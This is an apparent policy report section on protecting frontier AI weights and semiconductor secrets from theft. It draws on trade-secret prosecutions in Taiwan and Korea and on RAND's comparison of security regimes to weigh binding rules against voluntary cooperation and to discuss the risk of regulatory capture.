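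TSMC noticed something unusual in an internal investigation and told the authorities on 8 July 2025. Prosecutors charged three people 50 days later, on 27 August. In April 2026 a court sentenced one TSMC engineer, Chen, to 10 years in prison and three others to between two and six years. It gave a suspended sentence to a Tokyo Electron employee accused of destroying evidence. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court rejected the appeals of two former TSMC employees on 30 July, making their sentences final.

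Prosecutors also charged Tokyo Electron's subsidiary with failing to supervise Chen, the first case against a company under this part of the Act. The subsidiary admitted the offence and, with its Japanese parent, settled with TSMC, according to the newspaper *United Daily News*. The court suspended a fine of NT$150 million (about $4.7 million) on condition that the subsidiary pay NT$100 million to TSMC and NT$50 million to the treasury. Tokyo Electron says it found no evidence that the information reached anyone else.

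In the United States, Linwei Ding's espionage convictions did not stand because prosecutors could not prove that he meant to benefit a foreign government. Taiwan's prosecutors had an easier task because the charge concerned the use of a listed technology outside Taiwan. According to ARY News' *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer in trade secrets case* (2026), the court found that Chen had acted to improve his own performance at work, but it still sentenced him to 10 years in prison. A law like this is easier to enforce, but it can bring very long sentences for what is essentially commercial cheating between business partners in friendly countries.

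### South Korea's figures

South Korea has protected "national core technologies" by law since 2007. A company needs permission to export one it developed with public money, and must notify the government if it funded the research on its own. The National Intelligence Service, the country's main spy agency, advises companies on security and passes suspected cases to prosecutors.

According to government figures, the authorities detected 96 leaks or attempted leaks of industrial technology to other countries between 2019 and 2023. The annual number rose from 14 to 23, and the number involving semiconductors rose from 3 to 15. These figures can't show whether theft increased, because investigators were looking harder and nobody can count the leaks they missed. But the rise in semiconductor cases coincided with American export controls that made it harder for Chinese chipmakers to buy what they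 needed.

For years Korean courts were lenient. Trial courts decided 33 cases under the law in 2021, and 29 ended in an acquittal or a suspended sentence, according to a Korean business federation. Parliament has since raised the fines. Since July 2025, prosecutors no longer have to prove that the accused intended to benefit a foreign user, as long as he knew the technology would go abroad.

Computer security can do little to stop an experienced engineer from taking technology to a competitor. In December 2025, prosecutors in Seoul charged ten people over the transfer of Samsung's memory-chip technology to CXMT, a Chinese competitor. They allege that one researcher wrote down hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand before he left Samsung.

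### What carries over to AI

| Technology | Who holds it | Physical bottleneck | Copying | Civilian market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombs | A few governments | Uranium-235 and plutonium | Designs are easy to copy but useless without the material | None |
| Cryptography | A few dozen researchers around 1980, thousands of companies later | None | Very easy | Very large by the late 1990s |
| Advanced weapons | Thousands of contractors | Specialised factories | Files are easy to copy, aircraft are not | Small |
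| EUV lithography | One company | Rare components and skilled suppliers | Very hard | A handful of chipmakers |
| Advanced chips | Three leading manufacturers | EUV machines and very expensive factories | Hard, even with the instructions | Huge, but the product reveals little about how to make it |
| Frontier AI | Several companies in the United States and China | Advanced chips | Easy for weights, harder for methods | Hundreds of millions of users |

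AI resembles chipmaking in having few leading developers. Officials can meet with all the leading American companies at once, as they did before the September accord, and can get to know their security staff. Wallerstein thought voluntary review suited cryptography partly because the field was so small, the NSA understood the subject, and few papers caused problems. The NSA and CAISI have some of the necessary expertise in AI, but they will probably worry about a much larger share of new frontier models than the NSA did of cryptography papers.

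The precedents are less encouraging for secrecy across borders. Joliot's group alone ended the 1939 secrecy pact, although it wanted to keep the bomb from Hitler as much as the Americans did. Chinese AI developers share no such goal with Washington. They can also discover training methods for themselves, as the Stanford researchers rediscovered what GCHQ was hiding, so keeping a method secret may delay them by only months.

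Advanced chips are a physical bottleneck for AI, but they limit training more than use. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, they fit in the memory of about 25 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and running the model takes some additional memory. DeepSeek needed about 2,000 similar chips to train V3. A thief would need far more than 25 chips to serve millions of customers, but an intelligence service with one urgent task would not. Stolen weights are therefore much more useful to someone without a factory than a stolen chip recipe or a drawing of an EUV mirror.

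Weights and methods also leak in different ways. A trillion numbers are too many to copy by hand, so limits on outgoing data can protect weights, though such limits would not have stopped the engineers at Samsung or TSMC. But a good training idea may fit on one page, and an employee can remember it. Taiwan's approach of listing a technology and prosecuting those who take it abroad would apply fairly directly to methods, but it would do less against hackers who never enter the country.

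The Pentagon's approach depends on being an important customer. It can apply the same approach to the versions of AI models that the military buys, and a developer might use the same defences for the rest of its business. But Anthropic was able to refuse the Pentagon's terms, which a company that sold only to the military would have struggled to do.

AI's civilian market most resembles that of cryptography. ASML has few customers and can check each one, while an AI company sells access to millions of people and cannot be sure who they are. Keeping capable models scarce also weakens defenders, much as weak encryption once did. But encryption mostly protects its users, while an AI model that finds security flaws for a bank can also find them for a criminal. Governments therefore have a better reason to restrict access to AI models than the NSA had to restrict mathematics papers on cryptography.

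## Do binding rules or voluntary cooperation protect better?

In AI, as in some older industries, one company's weak security can hurt people outside the company. The United States has required some of these older industries, such as electricity and health care, to follow security rules, and has relied on voluntary cooperation in others. Each approach now has supporters who argue for applying it to AI, and their arguments rest on premises that can be tested separately.

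### The argument for binding rules

Arnold (2025) argues in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that Washington's light-touch policy leaves the country's most advanced AI research open to theft and sabotage. The economic argument for stricter rules starts from externalities, which here means the harm that a theft does to people other than the developer. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (White House Council of Economic Advisers, 2018) warns that externalities may lead even rational companies to invest less in cyber security than would be best for society.

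Suppose a developer has a 10% chance each year of losing its weights to a foreign state. The theft would cost the developer $2 billion and everyone else $8 billion, for example through attacks on banks and hospitals. A new security system would halve the risk for $150 million a year.

Yearly benefit to the developer: 0.05 × $2 billion = $100 million

Yearly benefit to everyone, including the developer: 0.05 × $10 billion = $500 million

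The developer would lose money by buying the system, although society would gain more than three times the cost. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015), a University of Maryland report, reprints a paper by Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and Lei Zhou that adds harm to others to a standard model of security spending. In their model, this harm justifies extra spending, but only up to about 37% of the expected loss to others, or roughly $300 million a year in this example.

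Developers also have their own reason to prevent theft, since they would lose valuable property. That reason is weakest when the thief is an intelligence service that wants a model for its own operations and won't compete for customers. The premise is therefore most convincing for theft by states, but nobody knows how large the harm to others would be. RAND researchers Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) note in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* that there is little precedent for a private company's AI security failure causing serious harm to society.

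Supporters of rules also argue that spending more on security than rivals puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. The RAND study cites former employees who described a lax approach to security, driven by a wish not to slow down. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) deals with accidents rather than theft, but it identifies a similar pressure in the race for market share. It adds that a disaster would hurt the whole industry's reputation, so the careless company would bear only part of the damage. It found far less evidence that frequent, minor accidents need government intervention, but theft of a frontier model by a state is closer to the rare disaster.

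Customers could reward the more secure company if they could tell which one it was. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, published by the Bank of Canada, models companies whose clients cannot observe their security spending. In the model, the companies spend too little, and a regulator can correct this by setting a minimum or making them pay for the harm to clients. Liability would work less well against the theft of AI models, because a victim such as a hospital may never learn which model its attackers used. A minimum would work only if the regulator could observe the security spending that clients cannot.

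OpenAI reportedly transferred engineers to security work in August 2026, which suggests that companies do not always put competition ahead of security. But the transfer came after years of warnings from employees.

The remaining premise is that voluntary effort is too low. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the Biden administration. Three of the 30 yes-or-no questions were about model weights, and asked whether the company had security practices for them, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access them. Companies averaged 17% on these three questions, and 11 scored zero.

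These results are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers counted only what companies had published by the end of 2024, and companies may have good reasons to keep their defences secret. Several of the 11, such as Salesforce and Adobe, were not leading developers of frontier models, and Meta published the weights of its main models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all scored above zero. The study mainly shows that the White House had no way to check whether companies kept their promises.

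A company can also change a voluntary promise when it becomes inconvenient. AI Lab Watch, a blog that criticises developers' safety practices, points out that Anthropic added an exception for insiders to its security standard shortly before the company had to meet that standard. The blog presumes that Anthropic could not meet the old version. That is a guess, but under a legal minimum the company would at least have had to ask someone else for the exception.

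### The argument for cooperation

Supporters of cooperation reply that threats change faster than rules. The RAND study cites government auditors who found in 2020 that the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cyber security guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade, and that some plants no longer found it relevant. But the department could have revised its own guidance without waiting for Congress. Voluntary standards can also be slow. NIST has started a project to produce early drafts of AI standards more quickly, although it may then recommend practices before anyone knows which work best.

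Another premise of the case for voluntary cooperation is that the government lacks the technical knowledge to write good rules. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures for protecting weights with existing security standards and found that several, including limits on a model's output and monitoring of access to its weights, had no formal standard. Detailed rules on these measures would be partly guesswork, but companies have no settled answers either, and the government usually knows more than they do about foreign intelligence services. The government's lack of technical knowledge is therefore a better argument against prescribing particular software than against requiring developers to show that their defences work.

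Cooperation also needs skilled officials, and the government does not always have enough. In early 2025, CISA lost some of the staff who carry out simulated attacks. One industry specialist told the RAND researchers that officials sent too much technical data that companies could get themselves, and too few assessments that would help executives decide how much to invest.

Opponents of rules also worry that staff will spend their time ticking boxes instead of improving security. Research on payment cards provides some evidence for this. Researchers tested the software that checks whether shops protect card data and found that some of it missed known flaws, so some shops received certificates despite serious weaknesses. But a security manager told the RAND team that detailed rules for classified information were easier to understand and follow. A checklist probably helps a company with poor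 security more than one whose engineers are already skilled.

American developers might also fall behind if rules slowed them down but not their Chinese competitors. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the general claim that a country must sacrifice AI regulation to stay ahead, and counts the idea that a lead will last among the claim's "failed assumptions". The claim is especially weak for rules against theft, because a country can't keep a lead for long if its competitors can copy its models.

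CSET makes a more practical case for cooperation. Comprehensive legislation may be years away, but agencies can start sharing their expertise under existing powers. Working with companies on best practices also shows lawmakers what they could realistically require. For example, officials might discover that no developer can reach a certain level of resistance to jailbreaks, and lawmakers could then avoid requiring it.

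### RAND's comparison of security regimes

Mitch and colleagues studied how the United States gets private companies in other industries to follow security standards. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025. They refer to seven regimes but list eight.

| Regime | What it protects | Who runs it | Can a company stay out? |
|---|---|---|---|
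| Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards | High-risk chemical plants | CISA, until the law expired in 2023 | No |
| Critical infrastructure standards for electricity | The power grid | The industry body NERC and a federal regulator | No |
| Nuclear reactor regulation | Nuclear power plants | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | No |
| Health privacy law (HIPAA) | Patients' records | Department of Health and Human Services | No |
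| National Industrial Security Program | Classified information held by contractors | A Pentagon agency | Yes, if it does no classified work |
| Defence contract clause on cyber security | Sensitive unclassified military data | The Pentagon | Yes, if it takes no such contracts |
| FedRAMP | Cloud services that federal agencies use | General Services Administration | Yes, if it doesn't sell to those agencies |
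| Payment card standard (PCI DSS) | Card data | An industry council | Yes, if it handles no cards |

The researchers concluded that a working regime needs four elements:

- leaders with enough authority, staff and expertise;
- clear security requirements;
- checks on whether companies meet them;
- penalties or rewards that make it worth complying.

A rule can require either a specific security measure or a result. Requiring a fence at every site makes little sense for a university laboratory that keeps dangerous chemicals on an open campus. If the rule instead requires keeping intruders away from the chemicals, the university can lock the building. But an official then has to judge whether the lock is good enough, which takes more time and skill than checking for a fence.

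In 2019, when the Pentagon still let contractors assess their own compliance with its binding rules, an audit of a sample of contractors found that they did not consistently apply the required controls, such as a second proof of identity at login. The legal duty was not enough without inspection, so inspection may matter as much as whether a rule is binding.

Most regimes use penalties sparingly. They usually give a company a deadline to fix a problem, and save fines for serious or repeated failures.

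### From voluntary to binding in electricity

The study does not call any regime a proven success, but its evidence suggests that the electricity regime comes closest. In 1965 a blackout cut off power to more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. The government recommended voluntary standards, which led to the creation of NERC. The whole industry had an interest in common standards because one company's failure can bring down its neighbours' networks.

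Some companies still did not fully follow the standards, and NERC itself asked for legal powers. After an even larger blackout in 2003, Congress gave it those powers in 2005. The industry still drafts the standards through NERC, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them and companies must comply. In 2019 NERC imposed a $10 million penalty for 127 violations of its security standards.

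Electricity regulation combines industry expertise with public authority, though the industry's role may also make the standards less strict. Government auditors found in 2019 that the standards did not fully cover the practices recommended by a leading standards body. The arrangement also took 40 years and two huge blackouts to develop. AI developers may never receive such an obvious warning, because the theft of a model doesn't interrupt a public service.

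### Too few inspectors for patients' records

The health privacy law shows how a binding rule can fall short. It covers more than a million health care providers, insurers and related organisations. In the law's early years, the Department of Health and Human Services relied mainly on these organisations to assess themselves, and rarely audited one unless someone complained or reported a breach. When it began to audit a sample on its own initiative, it found many lacked basic protection for electronic records.

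The department's investigative staff fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and reported incidents rose sharply. At one point it had 60 investigators, or about one for every 17,000 organisations. In 2024 its inspector general found that the audits were too narrow to show whether organisations protected records effectively.

Inspections would be much easier for a regulator of frontier AI, because it could visit each major developer several times a year. But it would need inspectors who understand both AI systems and foreign espionage, and AI companies pay such people far more than the government does.

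### RAND's four options for AI

Mitch and colleagues rated four ways to improve developers' security. In the table, a high burden is a disadvantage.

| Option | Security | Likelihood that companies comply | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
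| Self-regulation with public-private collaboration | Low | Low | Low |

Under the first option, Congress would turn CAISI into a regulator. A developer that used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model would have to defend the model against attacks by states, let the government carry out trial attacks, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines for the worst failures might start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day, up to a limit such as 2% of annual revenue. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would reach that limit after 78 days. The regulator could also stop a developer from training or releasing models until it fixed the problem.

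The second option would extend FedRAMP to AI developers that sell to federal agencies. Outside assessors would test a developer's security, and an authorisation might last two years. This could start sooner because it needs no new law, but developers could avoid it by giving up federal customers. For work with secret data, the plan asks for protection equivalent to SL5. RAND had concluded a year earlier that nobody could yet reach that level, so officials would have to lower the requirement or do without the models.

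An industry body would run the third option. It would arrange audits, publish a list of certified models and remove companies that failed to fix problems. Its members would know the technology best, but they would have reasons to keep the standards easy to meet. The last option relies on companies' own choices, supported by shared intelligence, joint standards, trial attacks by the government and help with vetting staff. It rates lowest on security because a company can decline the help.

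The ratings are the researchers' judgements. Without public data on how secure companies became under each regime, they could not determine which approach works best. They spoke to relatively few current employees of AI laboratories, and some federal experts were reluctant to take part during the change of administration. They looked mainly at American regimes, whose features sometimes reflected political compromise rather than good design. Their estimates of burden also vary, since another table in the study describes industry certification as a moderate burden.

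The high rating for government enforcement also depends on a capable regulator. CAISI could hardly inspect developers, run trial attacks and review security plans on its present budget. If Congress passed the law without funding the staff, enforcement might resemble that of health privacy rules more than that of nuclear power rules. Still, the order of the ratings is plausible, because only a law can bind a developer that refuses to cooperate.

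### Combining a legal minimum with government help

Suppose a law requires every large developer to monitor the systems that hold its model weights, report break-ins within 72 hours and pass an outside inspection each year. The NSA then learns that foreign hackers have found a way into a chip used to manage servers. It warns the developers in confidence, and a government team tests whether their defences would stop the attack.

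Congress could not have mentioned the chip in the law, because nobody knew about the attack at the time. But without the law, a developer might have no monitoring records to search for the hackers, and could also ignore the warning.

| Part | What it supplies | What it can't do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Legal minimum | Basic protection at every large developer, including reluctant ones | Keep up with new methods of attack |
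| Shared intelligence | Knowledge of what particular states are trying to do | Make a company act |
| State testing | Evidence of whether defences stop a skilled attacker | Check every system all year |
| Outside audits | Regular checks that a company does what it claims | Reproduce attack methods that only intelligence agencies know |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that private auditors with secure access to confidential information check developers' security and safety claims. This would avoid letting companies assess themselves or relying entirely on the government's expertise. But it would create a new conflict of interest if developers chose and paid their own auditors, as the companies that signed the September accord are doing. A regulator could reduce the problem by approving the auditors and occasionally repeating their work.

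Lawmakers would also have to decide which developers to cover. RAND's plan sorts developers by the computing power they use to train a model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) would instead apply the law to large AI developers as whole companies. That seems better for security, because a company's models may share networks, administrators and offices. A spy could then enter through a minor project and move on to the most valuable one.

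Companies may share less with the government if what they disclose can lead to fines. RAND's plan would send the results of government trial attacks to the regulator, which could make developers reluctant to show the testers their weakest systems. Congress could let the testers work separately from the regulator and report only serious problems that a developer refuses to fix. RAND also suggests starting with exercises in which government attackers and company defenders work openly together, so that the defenders can watch each step and improve their alarms.

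### When the regulator is also a partner and customer

In a combined system, officials would inspect a few companies, learn from them and buy their products. Regulators in this position risk capture, or coming to serve the interests of the companies they oversee. This can happen without bribery, because an inspector who learned the subject from a developer's engineers, and might like to work with them one day, will probably see many problems as they do.

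AI regulators would be tempted to rely on the companies' own experts, as the Federal Aviation Administration did when it let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX on its behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and Congress tightened oversight of such arrangements in 2020.

Officials may also treat companies unequally. A defence ministry whose analysts use one company's model every day would find it awkward to suspend that company for poor security. The ministry might also punish a supplier for refusing its terms. A California judge thought the Pentagon had done this to Anthropic, but an appeals court rejected the claim of retaliation.

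One remedy is to separate the roles. Until 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress then abolished it and gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. RAND's plan would put the AI regulator in the Commerce Department. That department also promotes American business and can cut off a developer's foreign users, as it showed in June 2026. An independent commission would take longer to set up, but companies would have less reason to suspect that an inspection was about trade policy or a contract dispute.

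Published criteria would make favouritism easier to notice, because outsiders could compare how officials treated two companies with similar failings. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already publishes violations, fines and orders on its website. CSET warns that too much secrecy about AI could also cause mistrust and misunderstanding abroad.

Companies also need a quick way to appeal. RAND's industry-led option includes a neutral panel for disputes over audits. RAND describes no equivalent for its government-enforced option, even though that regulator could stop a company from training models. A few judges or retired officials with security clearances could hear such cases within days. Any emergency restriction could stay in force until they decided, so an appeal would not give an attacker more time.

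The RAND study proposes a five-member board to oversee major decisions under its government-enforced option, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The board would offer less protection if the president could dismiss members at will. The regulator would also publish a yearly report on developers' compliance, without naming them. That would protect companies' secrets, but the public could not tell from it whether officials had been lenient with one of them. Committees in Congress could receive the names in a classified annex.

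Employees can reveal problems that inspectors miss. CSET wants them to have a secure channel for telling the government when a company breaks its promises or endangers national security. Ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal conduct, so they may not help someone who reports a broken voluntary commitment.

Reports to the legislature are more useful when someone independent checks them. Much of the RAND study's evidence on weak regimes comes from inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. They found the outdated guidance for chemical plants, the gaps in the electricity standards and the narrow audits of patients' records. The same auditors could examine a voluntary programme for AI developers, but they would struggle to tell whether it had failed unless it had clear goals.
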